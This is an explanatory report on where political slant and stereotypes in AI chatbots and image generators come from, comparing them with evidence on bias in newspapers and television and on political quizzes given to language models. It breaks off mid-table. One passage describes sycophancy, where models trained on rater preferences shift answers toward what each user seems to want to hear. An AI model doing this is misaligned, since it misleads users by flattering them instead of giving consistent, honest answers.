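# Political slant and stereotypes in AI systems: how far they come from the designers, and how they differ from bias in the press

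## How developers' choices reach an AI system's output, and what counts as bias

Chatbots and image generators answer a typed request with text or a picture. A chatbot writes its answers with a language model, a program trained to predict text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI build these systems, and hundreds of millions of people use them, including for political information. Researchers have reported two kinds of bias in the results. Some outputs lean towards one political side. Others link a sex, an ethnic group or an age to a job or character trait when the request did not, as when every picture of an engineer shows a man.

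The common claim that AI systems carry and amplify their designers' biases raises three separate questions. The first is whether the output is biased, and by what standard. The second is whether the bias comes from the designers, from the text and images the system learned from, or from its users. The third is whether the output is more skewed than its source. The answer to one does not settle the others. A chatbot could lean left even if its developers did nothing to cause it, and an image generator could reproduce the prejudices in its training pictures without adding to them.

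In this report, "the developer" means the company that builds a system, including the staff who make its design choices. "Designers' views" means the personal political and social beliefs of the owners and staff, which may differ a good deal from the rules they write for the product.

### The making of a chatbot

Building a chatbot starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Staff decide which websites and books to include, how much of each language to use, and what to remove as spam, pornography or abuse. They can make these decisions without considering politics and still affect the model's exposure to political views. For example, a filter that keeps prose resembling an encyclopedia and drops prose resembling a forum changes whose opinions the model learns from, even if the engineer who set it only wanted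 text with correct spelling.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with the kind of reply they want. Timoneda cites research in which about 13,000 pairs, and in one case only 1,000, were enough to teach a model to follow instructions that were not in its training examples. The habits of a small group of writers may therefore affect the model's answers on subjects that none of their examples covered.

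Raters, who can be people or models, then score the assistant's answers. In the standard procedure, the model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt and human raters rank them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts what a rater would prefer, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well on that prediction. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, this way with 33,000 prompts. The raters have a codebook, but Timoneda points out that such codebooks are full of judgement calls about values. A rater told to prefer the fairer of two accurate summaries of the abortion debate will often rely on a personal sense of what a fair summary sounds like.

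Developers also write down principles for their models. Anthropic publishes those for Claude, and Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* states that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Amanda Askell wrote most of it, so an identifiable person influences the product unusually directly, although Askell and Carlsmith warn that training may miss their ideals. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around a handful of core values in October 2026. OpenAI says that training models to obey or disobey according to its own idea of what is good for society would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It wants its models to follow a chain of command instead, though someone still has to write the rules at the top.

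Developers can also put principles directly into training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One of them is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

Once the model is in service, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The developer can change this prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that these instructions take precedence over the user's and that most providers keep them secret. They also report that within a few months Anthropic's instructions went from allowing some creative writing on sexual and violent themes to forbidding graphic versions entirely. A user who noticed the difference might easily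 attribute it to the model itself.

Written instructions are an unreliable way to shape a system's output, though. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about their effects. Some studies report that they reduce bias, while others report that they introduce or amplify it. A company that puts a line about balance in its system prompt probably wants balance, but the line is rather weak evidence of how its chatbot behaves.

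Developers may also place filters around the model. One program may block a request before the model receives it, and another may alter an answer before the user sees it. From the outside, a blocked request can look just like a refusal by the model.

### The making of an image generator

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, so its developer chooses both. If people write "female surgeon" under pictures of women and plain "surgeon" under pictures of men, the model learns to associate the bare word with men, however many women are in the collection. A filter against sexual images that wrongly discards more ordinary pictures of women than of men will leave a collection with a higher proportion of men than the web had. Developers may then tune the model towards pictures that raters like, so it also learns the raters' taste in faces.

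Some products also rewrite the user's request without showing the user the new version. If the user types "a doctor at work", a language model might expand this into "a middle-aged South Asian woman in a white coat, in a bright clinic", and the image model receives only the longer text. A developer can use this step to vary sex and ethnicity without retraining either model. A product's pictures can therefore look varied even when its image model is heavily skewed. A clumsy rewriting rule can also add variety where the request rules it out, as in a portrait of a particular historical figure. Counting the faces in a product's pictures measures the combined effect of the image model and the rewriting.

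### Four routes for bias

Timoneda distinguishes the guardrails that developers impose on purpose from the behaviour that emerges in training. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, write that design choices may build in an ideology "intentionally or inadvertently". This two-way split is too coarse for assigning blame, because an unintended effect could come from the staff, the training data or the users, so it helps to separate four routes.

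Designers' views can affect a system's output without anyone intending it. An engineer deletes text that looks low in quality, or a writer drafts an answer on immigration that seems fair to everyone in the office, and nobody notices a pattern because they share the same views. The ideal test would keep the data and written rules fixed, change the people, and check whether the output changes with their beliefs. Failing that, the best sign of designers' influence is a slant that matches the staff's beliefs and contradicts the company's rules. A match alone proves little, because if the staff happen to think like the people who wrote most of the training text, the same slant would appear with any staff.

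Deliberate company policy is easier to trace. There may be a published rule, or a dated edit to a system prompt and soon afterwards a change in the answers on only the topics the edit covers. Timoneda offers indirect evidence from 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. All six accommodated the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but Google's Gemma took no position on abortion with any user. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy, not a missing capacity. The pizza answers rule out incapacity, but they don't show that anyone decided on the restraint. Raters who dislike political opinions in a chatbot could train the same habit into it without a written rule.

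Skew inherited from training data is present before any rater or rule-writer influences the model. Researchers can look for it in the base model, or they can alter the data, keep everything else the same and train again. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, make such work possible outside the companies. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's answers can change with the language of the question. This suggests inheritance, because the company stays the same while the relevant training text differs, but it is weaker evidence, because the company's raters may also cover some languages better than others. Developers are still responsible for inherited skew, since they picked the text and could have corrected for it, but inheritance counts against the specific claim that the system carries its designers' own opinions.

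The last route is adaptation to raters and users. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and a model that developers train on those preferences learns to shift its answers towards what the user seems to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. A sycophantic model gives different users different answers to the same question. Researchers can isolate this effect by randomly assigning political identities to scripted users. To measure the raters' influence, they would have a different group rate the same answers and then retrain the model on the new ratings.

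In practice the routes are hard to separate. A single ranking may reflect a company rule in the codebook, the assumptions of the employee who drafted it and the rater's taste. Developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour, as Timoneda concedes. They usually test a system through an audit, in which researchers send it many chosen requests and score the replies, but this measures only the result of the process. Although their title implies a stronger claim, Buyl and colleagues likewise say that they did not try to identify causes, because they lacked information on how developers had designed most of the models.

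### Slant, stereotype bias and amplification

Slant is a consistent tendency to favour one political side, measured against a stated baseline. Stereotype bias is a consistent link between a social group and a trait, role or judgement that the request did not call for. For example, a system that consistently draws women when asked for a nurse shows stereotype bias, but one that does so when asked for a nun does not, because a nun is by definition a woman. Both definitions require consistency because the output of these systems depends partly on chance. One lopsided reply is not enough to establish either kind of bias, since even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer on a particular occasion, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

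Bias is measured against a baseline, which might be census figures, the training data, public opinion or an equal split. The right baseline depends on the question. Workforce statistics can show whether a model's pictures of workers are accurate, while a comparison with the training data can show how much bias the model itself added. In politics, the choice of baseline can determine whether a chatbot counts as biased. A chatbot that matched average Swedish opinion on abortion would be neutral by that standard but left-leaning by the American average.

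Amplification is output that is more skewed than a stated baseline, in the same direction. Its size is the gap between the two. For a group that the baseline already under-represents, let *b* be the group's share in the baseline and *y* its share in the output:

amplification = *b* − *y*

A positive result means that the output has shrunk the group's share further. Zero means that it has kept the skew unchanged, and a negative result means that it has reduced or reversed the skew.

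In a hypothetical occupation, women hold 30% of the jobs but appear in 20% of the training images and 10% of the generated pictures. Amplification is 20 percentage points when measured against the workforce and 10 when measured against the training images. Both figures are correct, but only the 10-point gap between the training images and the output comes from the model and the product around it. The other 10 points arose before the model existed, from whom people photographed, what they uploaded and what the developer collected.

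If the developer then adds hidden rewriting and the share of women rises to 45%, the output over-represents women by 15 points against the workforce but is still 5 points short of an equal split, so two critics could object to the same pictures for opposite reasons. Small samples can mislead too. Two women in twenty pictures is also 10%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 30%, a range too wide to show amplification against either the workforce or the training images.

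Taken literally, the claim that AI strengthens its *designers'* biases means that a system's answers are more biased than its designers' views. Testing this would require researchers to survey the developer's staff as well as question the chatbot, and to score both on the same scale.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Any baseline is open to the objection that somebody chose it, so Buyl and colleagues do without a neutral one. They had 19 language models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and compared how favourable the descriptions were, without calling any model neutral or biased. They argue that the differences between regions and languages support an older philosophical argument that neutrality is itself culturally and ideologically defined. A description of a Hong Kong opposition politician may read as plain fact in one country and as propaganda in another. They also draw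 on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between rival views to suppressing their differences. On this view, whoever defines "neutral" could abuse a law that demands neutral AI, and regulators would do better to require transparency about design choices and prevent monopolies.

Fisher and colleagues also think full neutrality is impossible. They argue that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Nor can anyone verify that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intention behind it is hidden. Unlike the sceptics, however, they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality comes in degrees, and they set out eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing every political question treats all sides alike but helps nobody,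 while refusing only one side's questions creates a bias of its own. A chatbot might avoid a question about how much of the budget schools should get by stating the current share, but some readers will take that as approval. Presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable, and it can make weak claims seem more credible than they are.

One of the eight is a test of consistency. Write *M*(*x* | *K*) for a system's answer to request *x* when it has background information *K*, and let *L* be different background information. The system passes if

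*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Nobody has to locate the political centre to check this.

Developers also test their models for political balance. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. It nevertheless gives models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair with one request from each political side, and compares the replies. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's healthcare policy and a few bullet points for the other's scores badly, whichever policy is better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model then checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering political opinions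 as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

This partly answers the sceptics. People on both sides can recognise unequal treatment of matched requests, such as a better essay for one party than for the other, without a theory of neutrality. But the tests cannot settle which subjects deserve equal treatment, and their designers must decide beforehand whether to include a topic such as vaccine safety. Anthropic wants several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI wants them where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so an employee at each company has to decide which subjects qualify. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of the available information may also differ between political sides, in which case perfect balance would reduce accuracy. The strictness of the test is also a choice. Anthropic remarks that fewer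 models will pass as more dimensions of even-handedness are added, and under OpenAI's rubric even the reference answers the company created to illustrate its own standard do not get a perfect score.

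## Where slant and stereotypes in newspapers and broadcasting came from

Printers and editors had to decide which opinions deserved equal treatment long before AI companies did. Much the same groups might bias the press and AI systems: owners, staff, audiences, advertisers and governments. Researchers can separate each group's influence more easily in the press, because hundreds of newspapers and television stations have different owners in different towns, and anyone can read or watch what they produce.

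### Printers, parties and advertisers

In June 1731, Benjamin Franklin published *An Apology for Printers* in his newspaper, the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, to answer people who were angry about an advertisement he had printed. The advertisement was a ship captain's notice for passengers, and its last line insulted the clergy. Franklin observed that people's opinions vary almost as much as their faces and that printing deals mostly in opinions, so a printer, unlike a carpenter, can't work for people of every religion without offending some of them. If printers waited until they were sure of offending nobody, he wrote, "there would be very little printed". He thought printers should let both sides of a dispute be heard and trust the truth to win a fair contest.

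The principle suited Franklin's business, because a colonial printer earned money from anyone who had something to publish and would lose half of those customers by taking sides. He still refused work that, in his own judgment, encouraged vice or could do someone real injury. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on political balance leave a similar judgment to their staff.

After independence, American newspapers took sides openly. In the 1790s Alexander Hamilton's allies supported the *Gazette of the United States*, while Thomas Jefferson gave Philip Freneau, who edited the rival *National Gazette*, a job as a translator in the State Department. Parties supported friendly papers with printing contracts and government posts. Slant in such a paper was the owner's declared policy, so readers knew what to expect.

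That changed in the decades around 1900. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), found that 11% of daily papers in American cities called themselves independent of any party in 1870, and 62% did in 1920. Their explanation is mostly economic. Cheaper paper, faster presses and growing cities let a successful daily sell far more copies, so a publisher who put off one party's voters lost more money than before. Advertising also encouraged independence. Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) found that independent papers were more common in parts of the nineteenth-century United States where advertising brought in more money. Rich towns might have had more of both for some unrelated reason, so Petrova also tested the link using local rules on billboards and newspaper distribution. These rules changed the price of newspaper advertising without any obvious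 direct effect on politics, and the link still held.

But the papers described themselves as "independent". A publisher could drop the party's name from the masthead and keep the party's opinions, and a paper that no longer needed a party's money needed money from advertisers. The figures show that commercial incentives could loosen the parties' hold on the press, but not that the papers became neutral.

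### Owners and readers

After most newspapers stopped declaring a party allegiance, researchers needed an indirect way to measure their slant. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the wording of news stories with the wording of politicians. One example is the American tax on inherited wealth. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called it the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post*, which has a liberal reputation, used "estate tax" nearly 14 times as often as "death tax". The conservative *Washington Times* used the two phrases almost equally often.

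To do this for the whole country, they first counted every two-word and three-word phrase in the 2005 record of congressional speeches, by party. They dropped phrases that newspapers rarely print, such as stock phrases from parliamentary procedure, and phrases too common to be informative. For each remaining phrase, they calculated a chi-squared statistic, which is large when the two parties' rates of use differ by more than chance would produce. They kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

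Next they estimated how strongly each of the 1,000 phrases is associated with ideology. They measured a politician's ideology by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that politician's district or state. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a straight line with intercept *a*ₚ and slope *b*ₚ through all members of Congress, with ideology on one axis and the phrase's share of the member's partisan vocabulary on the other. A positive slope means that members from more Republican districts or states tend to use the phrase more.

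Finally they counted the same phrases in the 2005 news pages of 433 daily papers, leaving out opinion columns and Associated Press stories where they could. If *f*ₚₙ is the share of phrase *p* in newspaper *n*, the paper's estimated slant is

slant of *n* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚₙ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

A phrase that both parties use equally has a slope of zero and does not affect the estimate. The method estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the paper were a member of Congress. The baseline is therefore Congress, and the method can rank papers against each other without establishing that any of them is unbiased.

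The method is also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, its estimates correlated at 0.61 with the members' known ideology. Squaring that gives 37%, so if newspapers are similar, about 63% of the variation in their measured slant is noise. A newspaper's measured slant can also reflect the subjects it covers rather than its politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the *Chicago Defender*, a historically black newspaper, because it so often used "African American", a phrase that marks a liberal speaker in Congress.

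Within a state, differences in the politics of local readers explained 22% of the variation in newspapers' measured slant. Differences between owners explained 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the remaining variation is noise. If only 37% of the total variation reflects real differences between papers, a rough calculation attributes about three-fifths of those differences to readers and about a tenth to owners.

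The slant of papers owned by the same company had a correlation of 0.29. But companies tend to buy papers in the same region, and the correlation fell to 0.09 once Gentzkow and Shapiro allowed for the state and the local vote. Political donations by owners and executives did not predict slant either. The link between readers' politics and slant could arise because conservative papers make their readers conservative. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used only the part of local politics that church attendance predicts, since a newspaper is unlikely to affect how often people go to church, and the link remained.

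They also estimated how much a publisher would lose by ignoring readers' preferences. In their model, a household's interest in a newspaper falls with the square of the distance between the paper's slant and the household's preferred slant. Sales by postal district fit this pattern, with right-leaning papers selling relatively better in the more Republican parts of the same city. A typical paper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit, though the margin of error is wide. The average paper was already close to its most profitable slant.

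Television gives a very different picture of owners. In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company with a conservative reputation, completed its purchase of 14 local stations from Bonten Media Group. Ten of the 14 produced their own news. Since other stations in the same towns served the same viewers and covered the same events, they can stand in for what would have happened without the sale:

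effect of the purchase = change at the bought stations − change at the other local stations

On this comparison, the stations Sinclair bought devoted about three percentage points more of their news programming to national politics, a rise of roughly a quarter over the usual level, and about one and a half points less to local politics. Their national political coverage also moved to the right. On a phrase measure adapted from Gentzkow and Shapiro's, the shift equalled about one standard deviation of the differences between local stations, which would be small in Congress but is large in local news. The stations had leaned slightly left before the sale, so Sinclair had not simply picked conservative ones. Viewers were not asking for the change either. The audience of a typical news programme fell by about 600 households out of 25,000, too small a drop to distinguish from no change.

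Both results can be true because they measure different things. Gentzkow and Shapiro's 4% is a share of the variation among more than 400 newspapers, most of whose owners probably cared more about sales than about politics. A single owner with firm views and a dozen outlets could change all of them and barely affect that figure. The Sinclair comparison covers an owner who did intervene, so it is evidence of what an owner can do rather than what owners usually do.

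A newspaper also stood to lose a good deal of money if it strayed from its readers' politics, whereas people who watch the local news for the weather, crime and sport may put up with politics they would not have chosen. Sinclair could save money by producing a segment once and sending it to all its stations. Cost probably explains part of the change in coverage, because the stations Sinclair bought also spent more time on scandals in the Trump administration, which a purely partisan owner would have had reason to avoid.

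Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026), in *Media Consolidation*, compared stations bought in the 2010s by the three largest American television groups to see whether other large owners behave like Sinclair. Mentions of local places fell by around 10% after Sinclair took over a station and rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did. Purchases by Gray made no detectable difference. Viewers hardly reacted to the changes, and Martin and colleagues point out that an unresponsive audience leaves owners freer to interfere, whether for money or for politics. The study's content measures cover local news, not left-right slant, so they don't show whether Nexstar or Gray shifted their stations' political slant.

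An owner may also intervene on one subject and leave the rest of the paper alone, which an average over a year's news would not show. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept this and cite Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. After Rupert Murdoch took over the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, the share of its coverage devoted to politics rose relative to that of the *New York Times*, a change that a test of partisan wording might not detect.

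### Journalists

American journalists are well to the left of the public, but how far depends on the measure. Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles wrote to more than 13,000 political journalists at newspapers, as they describe in Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose*. About 13% replied, and a third of those skipped the question about their politics. Of the rest, 78% identified with a side or leaned towards one, and eight in ten of these were liberals or Democrats. *Journalists’ networks* reports another survey of newspaper staff, which asked about ideology instead of party and found 49.6% liberal, 44.4% moderate and 6% conservative. *Anchoring in the past, tweeting from the present* uses a *Politico* survey of 82 reporters covering the 2016 presidential campaign, of whom 21% were registered Democrats, 8% were registered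 Republicans and about half were not registered at all.

The ratio of left to right is about four to one on party leaning, eight to one on ideology and under three to one on registration. Non-response could distort all of these figures, so Hassell, Holbein and Miles also estimated journalists' politics from the accounts they followed on Twitter. This measure covered many journalists who had not answered the survey, and it placed the average journalist to the left of Barack Obama.

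To find out whether these views affected the journalists' work, the three researchers tested how journalists choose which potential stories to take up, a decision readers never see. They emailed each journalist as an invented candidate for the state legislature, asking for an interview about the campaign, and randomly varied whether the candidate was a conservative or a progressive. Because the requests were otherwise comparable, a lower reply rate for conservatives would have been evidence of political bias in choosing stories.

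Hassell and colleagues found no ideological bias in journalists' replies to candidates' emails. Journalists were as likely to answer the very conservative candidate as the very progressive one, and liberal journalists did not favour the progressive. The researchers credit professional norms. Their survey respondents rated the importance of avoiding ideological bias at 8.5 out of 10, according to Salon's *Not fake news*. Hassell conceded to the magazine that people may not behave the way they say they do in surveys, a problem the email test was designed to get around.

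The study has limits of its own. Answering an email is a small commitment, and a reporter who interviews both candidates can still write a kinder article about one of them. In a talk abstract, Hassell (2018) described what appears to be the same survey and email test, and reported that journalists were more willing to cover candidates who shared their politics. The later analysis replaced that result, but the reversal is a reason for some caution because it suggests that the answer was sensitive to how the team handled the data. The finding also may not apply in other countries. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* describes "political parallelism", the degree to which a country's media are tied to its parties, and where those ties are close, journalists are more likely to select stories that suit their side.

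Srinivasan (2021), in *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?*, looked at the writing itself, by following journalists who had written for more than one outlet. Suppose the outlet would like articles with slant φ and the journalist would like to write with slant μ. The published slant *s* is then a compromise,

*s* = βφ + (1 − β)μ

where β is the outlet's bargaining power. When the same person writes for two outlets, μ stays put and any change in the writing must come from the outlets:

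*s*₁ − *s*₂ = β(φ₁ − φ₂)

β measures how much a reporter's slant shifts to match a new employer's. It is 1 if the reporter's writing shifts by the full difference between the two outlets, and 0 if it doesn't change. Srinivasan collected 500,000 articles from eight American news sites, including the *New York Times* and Fox News, and scored their political slant with a program trained on congressional speeches. For the 1,091 journalists who had written for several of the sites, β was about zero, so on average they did not change the slant of what they wrote to match their employer.

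For journalists who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces, however, β was almost exactly 1. The least experienced quarter of the journalists also adapted to their outlets. Editors can spot slant more easily in an article about an election than in one about schools or transport, where it is perhaps not worth arguing over. Most of the moves were between outlets that differed only slightly, so the estimates are less certain than they seem. They also don't rule out the possibility that outlets get the slant they want by hiring people who already have it.

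Journalists' own politics showed in their work. Srinivasan estimated their ideology from the politically active people who followed them on Twitter, and these estimates predicted the slant of their articles even among journalists covering the same subject at the same outlet. An ideological gap as large as that between the Democratic senator Cory Booker and the Republican Mitt Romney corresponded to a gap in slant about as large as that between the average *New York Times* and Fox News journalist. A reporter's beat could still explain some of the correlation, since someone who covers gun owners will probably use their vocabulary and attract them as followers.

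Other evidence suggests that journalists have some influence on slant but are not its main cause. A comparison of almost 700 newsrooms found that the staff's politics predicted slant even after allowing for readers' preferences. According to Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*, Conway and Boxell used machine learning to compare journalists with the outlets that employ them and concluded that journalists matter but outlets matter more. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose reporters live away from their readers, and found that those stories matched the readers' politics about as closely as the rest of the paper did.

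So a newsroom's beliefs don't by themselves determine what it publishes. They can affect coverage where editors aren't looking, but a professional norm, a boss or paying readers can keep them out. Explaining a newspaper's slant by the politics of its staff skips the step that most needs evidence, which is whether those politics affected what the paper published. The same is true of explaining a chatbot's slant by the politics of its developer.

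### Governments

Politicians in office can reward friendly outlets and punish hostile ones, but Gentzkow and Shapiro found little evidence that this is a major source of slant in American newspapers. If it were, papers should lean towards whichever party held power locally. Once they allowed for readers' politics, papers in states with a Republican governor were, if anything, slightly further to the left, and the data rule out a rightward shift of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation. The party of the area's members of Congress made no clear difference.

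Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their null result, which comes from a country with strong protections for the press, may not extend to places with more state ownership or less press freedom. They name Silvio Berlusconi's influence over Italian media as a counterexample. While he was prime minister, Berlusconi owned the largest private television company, and his office also gave him influence over the public broadcaster. In countries where the government appoints the editors, a newspaper's slant can be official policy, and its articles may later enter the training data of AI systems abroad.

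Concentrated ownership can also give governments influence over the news. Martin and colleagues cite the economists Besley and Prat, who argue that a government can suppress bad news more easily when it has fewer owners to win over. American rules limit how many major stations one company may own in a town, but an owner may still want the government's approval for the next purchase.

### Who appears in the news, and as what

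Researchers who study stereotypes in the press mostly count who appears in stories or photographs and in what role, then compare the totals with a baseline from outside the media. Martin Gilens's *Race and Poverty in America* (1996) did this for pictures of poor people in three American news magazines between 1988 and 1992. Black people made up 62% of the poor in the pictures but only 29% of the poor in the country. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to be poor, so the magazines had not invented the link between race and poverty, but their pictures roughly doubled the black share of the poor.

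Travis Dixon and Daniel Linz made a similar comparison for crime in 2000, using television news in the Los Angeles area. Black people were 37% of the suspects and offenders on screen and 21% of those arrested. Latinos were under-represented, at 29% on screen against 47% of arrests. Dislike of minorities alone would be unlikely to produce that combination, so the explanation must be partly which crimes the stations thought newsworthy and which stories were easy to film or familiar to viewers. Arrests are also a disputable baseline, because they depend on where the police patrol. If the police arrested black people too readily, the true exaggeration was larger than 16 points.

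The longest series of counts tracks women in the news. Volunteers in many countries have coded one day's news every five years since 1995 for the Global Media Monitoring Project, using the same form. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers 6 May 2025, when teams in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories featuring 58,563 people. Women were 26% of the people whom newspapers, radio and television showed, quoted or discussed, up from 17% in 1995 but only two points higher than in 2010. On news websites the figure was 29%.

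Women's share also depended on the role. They were 23% of the experts in print and broadcast news and 45% of the people who gave the view of an ordinary citizen. They were 19% of the politicians but 73% of the people whom stories identified only as homemakers or parents. Stories portrayed women as victims about twice as often as men. Women were 22% of the people in political news and 15% in sports news.

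An even split between men and women is the wrong baseline for some of these figures, because a reporter who covers a cabinet of men will quote men. For politicians, a fairer baseline is the share of women in national parliaments, which was about 27% worldwide in 2025. Against that baseline, the news under-represented women by about eight percentage points instead of thirty-one. This comparison is still rough, because reporters quote ministers and party leaders more than backbenchers, and fewer ministers and party leaders are women.

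Macharia and colleagues compared countries' scores on an index of equality in the news with their scores on an index of social attitudes to women. They conclude that reality cannot explain between 65% and 75% of the gender inequality in the news. This is useful evidence that the news does not simply reflect the society around it. But the unexplained share includes everything the attitude index fails to capture, including errors in both indexes, so it does not measure how much inequality newsrooms add.

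The project also found that female reporters include somewhat more women in their stories than male reporters do. WACC's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025), from the Christian communication charity that coordinates the count, reports that women were 29% of the people in stories by female reporters and 24% in stories by men. Women reported about 42% of the stories, so the combined figure is 0.42 × 29 + 0.58 × 24, or 26%, which matches women's overall share. If female reporters had written every story and nothing else had changed, that share would have risen only to 29%. Even that may overstate the effect, because men and women report on different subjects. In sport, for instance, women write 17% of the stories, and most of the people to interview are male players and coaches.

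Most of the gap therefore appears whether the reporter is a man or a woman. Politics was the largest subject in WACC's count, at 26% of the news, and men hold most senior political positions. Reporters on deadline also tend to call sources they already know. Such habits can produce stereotyped coverage even if nobody at the news organisation believes the stereotype.

### Whether more editors mean less slant

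Since one owner or reporter can skew a story, a natural remedy is to let more people edit it. Encyclopedias are a good test of this because experts write some and anyone can edit others, yet they cover the same subjects. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared articles on American politics in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Wikipedia. They used Gentzkow and Shapiro's method of matching phrases to the language of Congress, and counted an article as biased if it leaned either way.

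Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased overall. But they were also longer, and the two encyclopedias hardly differed per word. The gap between a pair of articles was smaller when Wikipedia's editors had revised theirs more often. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, take this as a sign that a crowd corrects what single editors miss, and note that an encyclopedia written by a language model replaces the crowd with a single author.

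Greenstein and Zhu could not assign the number of revisions at random, though. Articles with many revisions tend to be about famous people and events, which have better sources and attract editors from both sides. A thousand revisions by people who agree with each other would probably reduce slant much less.

Their earlier paper, *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), gives another reason for doubt. They followed about 28,000 articles on American politics over the site's first decade. The collection started out leaning Democratic and became more balanced, mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way. Most articles kept roughly the slant they began with, so the overall balance is of little use to a reader who looks up a single article.

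## Giving language models political questionnaires

Gentzkow and Shapiro worked out a newspaper's slant from the articles it printed. Researchers who study language models have more often given the model a survey or quiz written for people, told it to choose one of the listed answers to each question, and placed the result on a political scale. This method is quicker, and it is closer to surveying journalists about their opinions than to reading their work.

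The favourite quiz is the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001 with little revision. It lists 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eighteen statements count towards an economic scale from left to right, 43 count towards a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, and one counts towards neither. Every answer carries a fixed weight. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give the conversion to coordinates, which run from −10 to +10 with left and libertarian positions negative:

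economic coordinate = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

The quiz measures slant from its own zero point. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no reason to think that point matches average opinion in any particular country.

The early studies agreed that language models' answers leaned left. In 2023 Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT the Political Compass test, and its answers fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. In the same year Santurkar and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with those of people who had taken American opinion polls. The leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public. Rozado (2024) gave conversational models a range of standard political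 tests and found a consistent preference for left-of-centre answers.

Later work with more models has repeated the finding. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three quizzes to 26 models, ten times each, and 25 of the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Scores hardly changed between runs, so chance does not explain the pattern. But the word "libertarian" is misleading. The models' scores on the Compass's social scale barely correlated with their scores for attitudes to authority on another quiz (0.05), but correlated fairly strongly with their scores for cultural progressivism (−0.64). The social scale seems to reflect progressive answers about subjects such as religion and sex rather than distrust of the state.

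### Measuring the distance to Democrats and Republicans

Opinion surveys offer a better baseline than a quiz's zero, because researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real voters. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a question has several answers in order, and people may move from one answer to the next until two groups' answers match. The distance is the smallest average number of steps this takes. For a question with *k* answers, let *F*ᵢ be the share of one group that chose answer *i* or an earlier one, and *G*ᵢ the same share for the other group. Then

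distance = (|*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + … + |*F*ₖ₋₁ − *G*ₖ₋₁|) / (*k* − 1)

Dividing by *k* − 1 makes the largest possible distance 1. Here are invented answers to a question about a new tax on carbon emissions, with a model that answers once and chooses "favour":

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
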